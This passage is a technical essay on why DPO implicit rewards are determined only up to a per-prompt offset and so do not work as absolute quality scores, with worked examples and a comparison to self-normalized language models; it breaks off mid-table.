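# Can the reward values read off a fine-tuned policy be trusted as absolute scores?

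## What an implicit reward is and four ways to use it

An implicit reward is a score for a language model's response to a prompt. It is computed from two versions of the model. The *policy* has been fine-tuned on human preferences, and the *reference model* is a frozen copy from before that fine-tuning. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a positive constant. It is positive if fine-tuning made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely.

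Many well-known open models were fine-tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a variant of it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among them. Computing the score for such models requires no further training, only the two sets of probabilities. How far the score can be read as a mark for quality, like an exam grade, depends on where it comes from.

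### Response probabilities and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. The product becomes very small for long responses, about 6 × 10^-61 for 200 tokens at 0.5 each, so software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Here pi(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the policy, and pi_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model. For any prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1.

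Learning to predict text does not teach a model which of its possible answers people want, so developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the one a judge preferred. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, for instance, has 170,000 dialogues that each end in such a pair. Comparisons are easier to collect than grades. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

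Turning these labels into numbers takes a statistical model, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends on the difference between two rewards:

`P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid( r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) )`, where `sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)`

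Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. This is a crude model of human judgment, and Zhao warns that real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous instructions and disagreement about values. But it yields a simple loss function that depends only on the difference between rewards for the same prompt.

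### Reward minus a penalty for drift

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has two main steps. Developers first fit an explicit reward model, a language model with an added output that returns one number for a prompt and response. They then tune the policy to earn high reward without moving far from the reference model:

`maximize  E[ r(x,y) ] − beta × KL( pi || pi_ref )`

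The expectation is over responses sampled from the policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The constant beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Some penalty is necessary because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can settle on odd responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

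This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt. The quantity to average is the reward minus beta times the log-ratio, and both parts fit under one logarithm:

`r − beta log( pi / pi_ref )  =  −beta log( pi / [ pi_ref × exp(r / beta) ] )`

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum Z(x), the *partition function*. This is also the average of exp(r / beta) over the reference model's responses. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

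`pi*(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y) / beta ) / Z(x)`

In terms of this distribution, the whole objective becomes

`beta log Z(x) − beta × KL( pi || pi* )`

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals `pi*`, so `pi*` is the optimum. `pi*` shifts the reference model's probabilities toward high-reward responses, but only slightly when beta is large. As beta approaches zero, `pi*` concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those to which the reference model gives nonzero probability.

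As a recipe the formula is of little use, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

`r(x,y) = beta log( pi*(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) + beta log Z(x)`

The first term is the implicit reward of the optimal policy. The second is the *prompt offset*, the amount by which that implicit reward falls short of the reward. It differs from prompt to prompt but is the same for every response to one prompt. So when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts the reward of a rejected response from that of a chosen one, the offset appears twice with opposite signs and drops out. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. Putting the trainable policy in place of the unknown optimal one, and taking the negative logarithm of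 the predicted preference, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

`−log sigmoid( beta log[ pi(chosen|x) / pi_ref(chosen|x) ] − beta log[ pi(rejected|x) / pi_ref(rejected|x) ] )`

Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset. Each step raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with larger updates for pairs that the current implicit rewards rank in the wrong order. Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy.

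The method trains policies well. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, Rafailov and colleagues found that their DPO policy beat the human-written reference summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. Such results are about the text a policy writes, and they don't support reading its scores as absolute, because the loss doesn't include the offset.

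*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes beta log Z(x) in the implicit reward, while Rafailov and colleagues use the term for the log-ratio term alone. The narrower definition is the practical one because it covers exactly what a user can compute. Lai and colleagues also point out that any policy is optimal for some reward, namely its own log-ratio term plus a constant for each prompt. An implicit reward is therefore always the exact reward of some objective, but whether it matches the reward behind the judges' choices depends on how well training went.

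### One prompt, three responses

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg to get a hard yolk?", only three responses exist, and beta is 1. The rewards below are invented, and a real user would not know them.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About ten minutes." | 0.20 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |
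| "It depends on the egg." | 0.50 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| "Two minutes." | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |

The products sum to Z = 3.137, and dividing each by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The prompt offset is log 3.137, or 1.143. Adding it to the last column recovers the rewards 2, 1 and 0.

The differences between implicit rewards are exactly right, with each response beating the next by 1, as in the reward column. But each implicit reward is too low by 1.143. "It depends on the egg" has a positive reward and a negative implicit reward, because the optimal policy gives it a little less probability than the reference model did. A score of zero therefore means only that fine-tuning left the response as likely as before. The scores for a prompt can't all be positive, since both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

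The offset, beta log Z(x), is the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on the prompt, which is why Rafailov and colleagues describe it as a soft value function. In the example, always answering "About ten minutes" would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log(1 / 0.20), or 1.609, for a net of 0.391. Staying with the reference model would earn an average reward of 0.9 with no penalty. The optimal policy nets 1.143, which equals the offset. The offset is high where the reference model already gives good answers, and the implicit reward measures only how much a response's reward exceeds it.

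### Four uses, in rising order of demand

The least demanding use is to rank answers to the same prompt, either to pick the better of two or to draw several and keep the best. This only requires that better answers to that prompt get higher scores. The offset doesn't affect the ranking, and neither does beta, since multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when it examines DPO-tuned policies alongside explicit reward models. It includes the partition function in the reward, then notes that this term can be ignored when comparing responses to the same prompt.

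Measuring the gap between two answers requires more than ranking them, because the difference in scores must match the difference in reward in size as well as sign. For their main measurement, Zang and colleagues pass the gap through the sigmoid to get a model's confidence in the preferred response, then check whether perturbations such as typos lower it. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap to choose which preference pairs to train on. The offset still cancels, even in a list of gaps from many prompts, because each gap is between two answers to the same prompt.

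Beta matters here. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as the coefficient that converts log-ratios into units of reward. Setting beta to 0.1 in the egg example reduces the gap between the first two answers from 1 to 0.1, and the predicted chance of preferring the better one from 73% to 52%. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default and 0.5 for Reddit summaries. Someone who downloads a policy without knowing its beta can use it to rank responses but cannot tell how strongly one is preferred over another. Even with the right beta, the gap gives a preference probability only to the extent that the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges and training fitted the policy. This can be tested on fresh pairs. Among those with a gap of 1, judges should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

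The offset matters when comparing answers to different prompts. A second prompt, "What is the capital of France?", has the same reference probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 but rewards of 3, 3 and 2, since even the hesitant "Paris, I think" is a decent answer. Its offset is 2.790 and its implicit rewards are 0.210, 0.210 and −0.790. "About ten minutes", with a reward of 2, has an implicit reward of 0.857 and so outranks a plain "Paris" with a reward of 3. Such comparisons are sound only if the offset is the same for all the prompts involved, or if the user knows each offset and adds it back. The rewards themselves must also share a scale across prompts, which preference pairs cannot establish because they only compare answers to the same prompt.

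*Poolwise* (2026), a study of reward models used for selection across prompts, sorts common operations by whether their results change when a prompt-specific constant is added to the score of every response to a prompt. Comparing two responses to the same prompt, or picking the best of several, gives the same result. Keeping the top-scoring fraction of a pool drawn from many prompts does not, because the constants change which items are kept. Ranking policies by their average score looks like a comparison across prompts, but the ranking stays the same if every policy answers the same prompts and one scorer scores all the responses, because each prompt's constant then affects every average equally.

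The most demanding use is a fixed threshold, where a system accepts any response that scores above some number and blocks or reroutes the rest. Scores must be comparable across prompts, including prompts nobody has seen yet, and there must be a reason why this particular number separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. If all prompts shared one unknown offset, a modest set of labelled examples would be enough to find the cutoff, but when offsets vary, a suitable cutoff may not exist. Suppose the aim is to accept every answer with a reward of at least 2. "Paris, I think" meets that standard and scores −0.790, while "It depends on the egg" falls short and scores −0.143, so any threshold low enough to accept the first also accepts the second.

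Explicit reward models trained on preference pairs have a similar weakness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that a single Bradley-Terry score has no intrinsic meaning as a probability, and that routing and safety gating need an extra calibration layer to convert scores into probabilities. To correct offsets that vary by prompt, that layer would have to take the prompt into account. A layer that used only the score and gave higher scores higher probabilities would still rate the vague answer about the egg above the correct one about Paris.

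## What preference training fixes and what it leaves open

Suppose every answer to the egg question earns 100 extra points, so that the rewards are 102, 101 and 100 instead of 2, 1 and 0. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model still prefers each answer to the next 73% of the time, because the gaps are still 1. The extra amount can also differ from prompt to prompt. For any function f of the prompt,

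`[ r(x,y1) + f(x) ] − [ r(x,y2) + f(x) ] = r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)`

so no comparison between two answers to the same prompt can reveal f. Collecting more pairs doesn't help. Neither does asking judges to put several answers in order, since Rafailov and colleagues prove the same invariance for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings.

The optimal policy doesn't depend on f either. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies exp(r / beta) by the same factor for every response to the prompt. It also multiplies Z(x) by that factor, so the two cancel. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Any reward in the right equivalence class is enough for training a policy, but comparing scores across prompts requires a particular one, and the labels don't determine which.

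### The accidental zero of explicit reward models

An explicit reward model computes its score with a linear layer on top of a language model's last internal state. If that layer has a constant term, raising it by 5 raises every score by 5 but does not change the differences between scores, so the training loss stays the same. The term's gradient is therefore exactly zero, and the term keeps its initial value unless something outside the loss, such as weight decay, changes it.

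Training does shift the part of the offset that varies by prompt, but only as a side effect. The same weights produce both the gaps and the levels, so an update that widens the gap between two answers also shifts the levels of both, as well as the levels on other prompts. Where the levels end up depends on the architecture and the initialization. They may be sensible, since a network that has learned to reward accuracy on thousands of prompts may give accurate answers similar levels on new ones, but the loss does not correct the levels if this fails to happen.

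Some developers set the level afterwards. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work that normalizes rewards to average zero or subtracts the reward of a human-written answer. Subtracting a single average from all scores does not change the differences between prompts. The human baseline varies with the prompt and gives zero a clear meaning, "as good as what a person wrote", but it requires a human answer for every prompt, and a single answer is a noisy standard. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar subtraction to train one policy against several reward models. It measures the policy's gain over a baseline policy under each model, so constant differences between the models cancel.

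### The zero that DPO selects

An implicit reward does have a definite level. Dividing it by beta and taking the exponential gives pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x), and averaging that ratio over the reference model's responses gives

`sum over y of  pi_ref(y|x) × exp( implicit reward / beta )  =  sum over y of  pi(y|x)  =  1`

This is the *normalization identity*. It is pure arithmetic, so it holds at every step of training, even for badly trained policies, as long as the policy gives no probability to responses that have zero probability under the reference model.

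Exactly one reward in each equivalence class satisfies the identity. There is at most one because adding f(x) multiplies the average by exp(f(x) / beta), which equals 1 only when f(x) is zero. There is at least one because subtracting beta log Z(x) from any reward in the class produces it. Rafailov and colleagues use this to show that DPO loses no generality by writing rewards as log-ratios, because it can still represent one member of every class.

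An implicit reward has an exact zero on every prompt, which an explicit reward model lacks. But a reward of zero means only that the fine-tuned policy and the reference model give the response the same probability, not that the response is acceptable.

The scores of single tokens are relative too. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a separate decision and shows that DPO fits an *advantage*, the reinforcement learning term for how much an action adds to the value of the current situation. A token's score is its reward plus the change in soft value that the token brings. Over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt. The sum over a partial response also includes the soft value of what may still follow. A high score halfway through an answer can therefore reflect good prospects for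 the rest, even if a judge would reward nothing written so far.

### Average scores and the source of the text

Averaging the implicit reward itself, without the exponential, gives two results about its sign:

`average over the reference model's responses  =  −beta × KL( pi_ref || pi )`, never positive

`average over the policy's responses  =  beta × KL( pi || pi_ref )`, never negative

Both follow from the definition of the KL divergence, which is never negative. In the egg example, the averages are −0.243 and 0.232. The two cases have the same prompt, answers and rewards, and differ only in the source of the sampled answers.

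This affects how to read the curves that engineers watch during training. If both responses in each preference pair came from the reference model, the average score on fresh pairs, taken over chosen and rejected responses together, is −beta KL(pi_ref || pi). The chosen responses therefore average half the mean margin minus beta KL(pi_ref || pi), which can be below zero while the margin is wide and the policy is improving. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that a fall is expected when the reference model was fine-tuned on the chosen responses before DPO. Developers often do this, as Rafailov and colleagues did for the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The chosen responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average score should drop below zero as the policy moves away from it.

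A high average reward on the policy's own responses doesn't measure quality either. It equals beta times the distance the policy has moved from the reference model, whether that move made its responses better or worse. If a policy learned to write gibberish that the reference model would almost never produce, that gibberish would get a very high average score.

### An easy prompt and a hard prompt

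The reversal between the egg and Paris questions can become extreme, even when nothing has gone wrong in training. Suppose beta is 0.1, the policy is exactly optimal, and rewards run from 0 to 1 on the same scale for every prompt. On an easy prompt, 90% of the reference model's answers are perfect, with reward 1, and the rest have reward 0. On a hard prompt, 1% of its answers are mediocre, with reward 0.6, and the rest have reward 0.

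| Answer | Reward | Share of reference answers | Share of optimal policy's answers | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, perfect | 1 | 90% | 99.9995% | 0.011 |
| Easy prompt, wrong | 0 | 10% | 0.0005% | −0.989 |
| Hard prompt, mediocre | 0.6 | 1% | 80.3% | 0.439 |
| Hard prompt, wrong | 0 | 99% | 19.7% | −0.161 |

For the easy prompt, Z is 0.9 × e^10 + 0.1, or about 19,824, and the offset is 0.989. For the hard prompt, Z is 0.01 × e^6 + 0.99, or about 5.02, and the offset is 0.161. Subtracting each offset from the rewards gives the last column, where the mediocre answer scores about forty times as high as the perfect one.

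Better training could barely raise the perfect answers' score, because a policy cannot give a group of answers more than 100% of its probability. If the reference model gave the group a share s, and all its members have the same score, that score is at most beta log(1 / s). The perfect answers had a share of 90%, so their ceiling is 0.0105, which they have nearly reached. The mediocre answers had a share of 1%, so their ceiling is 0.461. An answer can have a high implicit reward only if the reference model rarely gave it, so perfect answers to easy questions, which the reference model already gives often, get low scores.

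Choosing another beta doesn't solve this. With a very large beta, the offset approaches the reference model's average reward on the prompt, and the perfect answer scores 0.1 while the mediocre one scores 0.594. With a very small beta, the offset approaches the highest reward available on the prompt, so the best answer to every prompt scores close to zero, whether its reward is 1 or 0.6.

### Gaps without an upper limit

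The offset cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but the difference between their rewards can still be wrong. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that judges always prefer to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however large beta is, even though beta is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model.

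Judges seldom all agree, but a small sample of them often will. If 80% of judges prefer one answer, the correct reward gap between the two answers is log 4, or 1.39. Three judges picked at random will all favour that answer 51% of the time, and a single judge's label can't show any disagreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* notes that preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. With one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and never reaches a minimum.

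Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with three possible responses and one label for each of the three pairs, all consistent with a single order. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy put nearly all its probability on the top response at every regularization strength they tried. Fisch and colleagues prove a similar result for the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. They write that beta can slow the approach to the extreme solution but doesn't change that solution.

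Language models can't fit each pair as freely as these toy policies can, because the same weights serve many pairs and opposing labels on similar pairs limit how far the gaps grow. Developers also stop training long before the gaps become extreme. So the toy results don't show how inflated the gaps are in any particular released model, only that the labels may set no limit on the gap. If they set none, its size depends partly on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

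Explicit reward models have the same infinite target. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, they avoid it in practice because developers regularize them, and the resulting underfitting keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Their reward gaps are therefore finite, but the size of those gaps depends partly on the regularization. Fisch and colleagues extend this benefit to the policy by using a squared-error loss to match its implicit reward gaps to the finite gaps of an explicit reward model. Because these targets are still differences, the method leaves the prompt offset undetermined, as DPO does.

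Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead propose identity preference optimization (IPO), in which each labelled pair pulls the implicit reward gap toward 1/2 in favour of the chosen response. Conflicting labels average out, so if there are only two responses and 80% of judges prefer the first, the gap settles at 0.3. If the judges are unanimous and the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, the trained policy gives the preferred one a probability of sigmoid(0.5 / beta), which is 62% at a beta of 1 and 99% at a beta of 0.1. DPO pushes it toward 100% at either beta.

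At the optimum, however, an IPO gap equals the difference between two win rates, each measured against the responses that developers sampled for comparison. It is not a log-odds, so passing a gap of 0.3 through the sigmoid would give 57% where the judges' actual preference is 80%. The gap also depends on which other responses were sampled. Suppose A always beats B and both always beat C. If the sample contains A and B equally often and never C, A wins 75% of its comparisons and B 25%, counting a response against itself as half a win, so the gap is 0.5. If 80% of the sample is C and the rest is split evenly between A and B, the win rates are 95% and 85%, and the gap is 0.1, even though the judges' opinion of A and B is the same. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the IPO optimum as an explicit function of the preference probabilities, the sampling distribution and the reference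 model.

Even with plentiful labels and a good fit, a reward gap of a given size may not mean the same thing on every prompt. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that judges are equally noisy everywhere. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* lets the noise vary, so that the preference probability is the sigmoid of the reward gap divided by the prompt's noise level. Doubling both the gap and the noise leaves this probability unchanged, so preference labels determine only their ratio. If judges choose the better answer 73% of the time on both a factual question and a request for a poem, the reward gap may still be twice as large for the poem, provided the noise is too. The ratio is enough to predict how often judges will prefer an answer, but not to tell on which prompt the better answer matters more.

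### Policies that cannot represent the true rewards

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can take any distribution over responses. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study the case where it cannot. Each setting of the model's parameters gives one implicit reward function, and together these functions form a limited set. Given unlimited labels from perfect Bradley-Terry judges, DPO finds the function in this set whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by total KL divergence with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the dataset. The result depends on these frequencies unless the set contains the true reward, up to a shift for each prompt.

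Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a reference model that gives each a probability of one third, and a policy with a single adjustable number t:

`probabilities proportional to  e^t,  e^−t,  1`

For any t, the first response scores beta × t above the third, and the second scores beta × t below the third. The true rewards put the first response 1 above the third and the second 2 above the third. No value of t produces both gaps, so training can only reach a trade-off between them.

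If beta is 1 and nearly all the labelled pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO fits that gap well, with t at about 1. The implicit rewards then score the first response 2 above the second, although the second is really better by 1. The second response is the best of the three but now scores lowest. Its probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the policy's average reward drops from the reference model's 2 to about 1.85. If nearly all the pairs instead compare the first response with the second, t is about −0.5. The best response then ranks first, and the average reward rises to about 2.20, but the third response still outranks the first.

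Neither noise nor a shortage of labels causes this failure, and it affects even the least demanding use of the scores, ranking answers to the same prompt. Gopalan and colleagues argue that it also applies to real policies with billions of parameters, because the number of possible prompts and responses is far larger still. Fisch and colleagues have the opposite worry, that the parameters far outnumber the training pairs. Both can be true, because a model can be flexible enough to fit every label it trains on and still be unable to represent the right rewards for everything else. How often this reverses a ranking in a real language model is harder to say, and can't be determined from a policy with one parameter.

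The same paper offers indirect evidence from a modified method, AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training response and allows only corrections that, to a first approximation, would not change the policy that reinforcement learning would find. The authors trained Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. This fits the diagnosis, although the extra variables could also have helped by absorbing errors in the labels. AuxDPO fits the labels with the log-ratio plus the correction, and the corrections exist only for training responses. Someone who reads scores off the policy can therefore compute only the log-ratio, which is just part of the reward that the method fitted.

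### Likelihood displacement

A preference pair constrains the two responses in it, but most of a policy's possible responses are in no pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, of which one was chosen, one was rejected and one was never judged. The table shows two policies that training might produce when beta is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Policy A probability | Policy A score | Policy B probability | Policy B score |
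|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.40 | 0.727 | 0.598 | 0.20 | −0.693 |
| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.073 | −1.705 | 0.02 | −2.996 |
| Unseen | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.78 | 1.361 |

Under both policies, the chosen response scores 2.303 above the rejected one, so the DPO loss is the same, 0.095, down from 0.693 before training. The normalization identity also holds for both. But Policy B has halved the probability of the response that judges preferred and moved most of its probability to a response the data contain no information about.

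*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

For the two responses in the pair, displacement resembles another prompt offset, since moving from Policy A to Policy B lowers both scores by 1.291. But the unseen response's score rises, from 0.598 below the chosen response's score under Policy A to 2.054 above it under Policy B. With Policy B, someone who draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest implicit reward would get the unseen response, regardless of its quality.

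Policy B can result even when training is complete. In an example with three responses and labels for only two, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the IPO loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two labeled responses but leaves infinitely many optimal policies. The optimum becomes unique if the comparisons cover every response that the reference model can produce, which no real dataset does. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same objection to both DPO and IPO, which control the ratio within a pair but do not hold either response near its reference probability. In the setting that Fisch and colleagues analyze, a policy can minimize the DPO loss with nearly all its probability on responses outside the dataset, as long as the preferred responses keep some probability while the rejected ones approach zero.

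DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer in real models. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell on average from 0.99 to a low of 0.03. A fall of that size gives the preferred answer an implicit reward of about −3.5 times beta. Much of the probability went to benign variants such as lower-case "yes". But when they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most.

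In their explanation, training pushes the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors that represent the preferred and rejected tokens. If the two vectors are similar, as with "No" and "Never", most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may point toward a third token with an unrelated or opposite meaning. The same happens with longer responses when the model's internal representations of the two texts are similar. Fisch and colleagues find a related pattern in a simplified model that ignores word order, where DPO shifts probability toward texts that merely repeat the words whose counts in the preferred response most exceed their counts in the rejected one.

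Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues attribute falling scores to the choice of reference model, because the average score of the preferred responses must drop when they resemble samples from that model. This explains some of the decline, but Razin and colleagues also observed it in models that had not first been fine-tuned on the preferred answers. The average also does not determine which responses gain the lost probability. In safety training, probability can shift from refusals to harmful answers.

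## What self-normalized language models showed

Scores with an unknown constant for each input are an older problem than preference training. A neural language model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score s(w,c), which depends on the word w and the context c, meaning the words before it. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

`p(w|c) = exp( s(w,c) ) / Z(c)`, where `Z(c)` is the sum of `exp( s(w,c) )` over the vocabulary

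Standard training maximizes the log-probability of the word that came next. Kim (2026) shows in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* that this does not determine the overall level of the scores. Adding the same number to every score in a context changes log Z(c) by that number but doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss has no gradient in that direction. Raw scores can therefore rank words within one context, but comparing them between contexts requires log Z(c).

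Calculating Z(c) used to require a lot of computation, because finding the probability of one word meant scoring tens of thousands. Several groups tried to avoid the sum by training *self-normalized* models, in which log Z(c) stays close to zero in every context and the raw scores can serve as log-probabilities. Because a vocabulary is small enough to sum over when necessary, researchers could measure exactly how far these scores were from a common scale.

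### Learning a probability by comparison with noise

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, introduced a way to fit models that nobody can afford to normalize. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, then developed the theory at length. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) mixes real data with artificial samples from a noise distribution whose formula is known, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If there are k noise samples for every data sample, Bayes' rule gives the best possible classifier:

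`P(data | u) = sigmoid( log[ p_data(u) / p_noise(u) ] − log k )`

So an optimal classifier has learned the log-ratio of the two distributions, and adding the known log p_noise(u) gives log p_data(u). To fit a model this way, we build the classifier from the model, replacing log p_data(u) with the model's raw score plus a number c. Here c stands for −log Z, and training adjusts it like any other parameter.

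Maximum likelihood can't learn c, because raising it makes the data look more probable without limit. In NCE the noise samples prevent this. Suppose the data are one-word answers, 80% "yes" and 20% "no", and the noise is an equal number of answers, half "yes" and half "no". Of all the "yes" answers, 62% are data, which is a log-odds of 0.470. Adding log 0.5 gives −0.223, the logarithm of 0.8. Of all the "no" answers, 29% are data, a log-odds of −0.916, and adding log 0.5 gives −1.609, the logarithm of 0.2. The two probabilities sum to 1 without being constrained to. Raising both scores by 1 would leave the gap between them unchanged, but the classifier would then assign "yes" an 81% probability of being data and "no" a 52% probability. Its loss would be larger on both.

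Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the NCE objective has a single maximum, at the true log-probability. The noise must cover every region where data can occur, because the classifier learns nothing about regions without noise samples. They also recommend noise that resembles the data, because the model learns little from an easy classification task. If noise and data have the same distribution and the model is already normalized, using one noise sample per data point gives estimates with twice the variance of maximum likelihood, and using ten gives 1.1 times the variance.

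Without the step that adds log p_noise(u), the result is a log-ratio instead of a log-probability. The word-embedding method word2vec omits this step in its *negative sampling* loss. Dyer (2014) argues in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling* that this loss is useful for learning word representations but, unlike NCE, is not a general way to estimate probabilities.

An implicit reward divided by beta is also a log-ratio of this kind, with the policy in place of the data and the reference model in place of the noise. Given equal numbers of responses from the two models, sigmoid(implicit reward / beta) is exactly the probability that a response came from the policy. A classifier could estimate this probability correctly without any information about the response's quality.

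### Fixing the normalizer at one

NCE as first proposed fits one distribution with one normalizer, but a language model has a separate distribution for every context. In *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, Mnih and Teh (2012) first learned a normalizer for each context in the training text and stored them in a hash table. This was hard to extend to long contexts, most of which are unique. They then fixed every normalizer at 1 and found, to their surprise, that the models performed just as well. They attributed this to the model having so many free parameters that it can easily adjust its scores to sum to about 1 in each context.

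NCE made training much faster. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, maximum likelihood took 21 hours and reached a perplexity of 163.5, while NCE with 25 noise words per training word reached 163.1 in an hour and a half. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so lower is better.) Mnih and Teh divided by the exact Z(c) before computing these perplexities, so their result shows that fixing the normalizers didn't harm the relative scores of words in a context, but not how close the raw scores were to log-probabilities.

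Devlin, Zbib and colleagues, in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, needed the raw scores themselves. Their 2014 translation system looked up about 1,200 word probabilities for each word of the source text, and computing Z(c) took most of the time. They kept the softmax during training but added a penalty, so that training maximized

`log p(w|c) − alpha × ( log Z(c) )²`

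The constant alpha sets the strength of the penalty. They measured its effect on held-out Arabic-English text.

| alpha | Average log-probability per word | Average size of log Z, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.82 | 5.02 |
| 0.01 | −1.81 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | −1.83 | 0.68 |
| 1 | −1.91 | 0.28 |

With the chosen alpha of 0.1, raw scores were typically off from the true probabilities by a factor of about two. Skipping the normalizing sum made each lookup about 15 times faster and reduced translation quality only slightly.

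The last column of the table combines two errors, a constant offset in log Z and variation in log Z across contexts. If log Z were 5.02 in every context, subtracting 5.02 from every score would give exact log-probabilities. The column would show the same number if log Z were 5.02 in half the contexts and −5.02 in the rest, but then no single correction would help.

The penalty is still in use under the name Z-loss. Kim lists Google's PaLM language model among the systems that used it. These models use it to keep training stable by preventing very large raw scores, and they still divide by Z(c) to get their probabilities.

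### Mean and spread across contexts

Goldberger and Melamud (2018), in *Self-Normalization Properties of Language Modeling*, separated the two kinds of error. They computed log Z(c) for the contexts in a validation set and reported its mean and its standard deviation, here called the spread. Their models were recurrent networks of four sizes. On the Penn Treebank, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, they got these results for NCE with all normalizers fixed at 1 and for ordinary softmax training:

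| Units per layer | NCE spread | Softmax spread | NCE mean | Softmax mean | NCE perplexity | Softmax perplexity |
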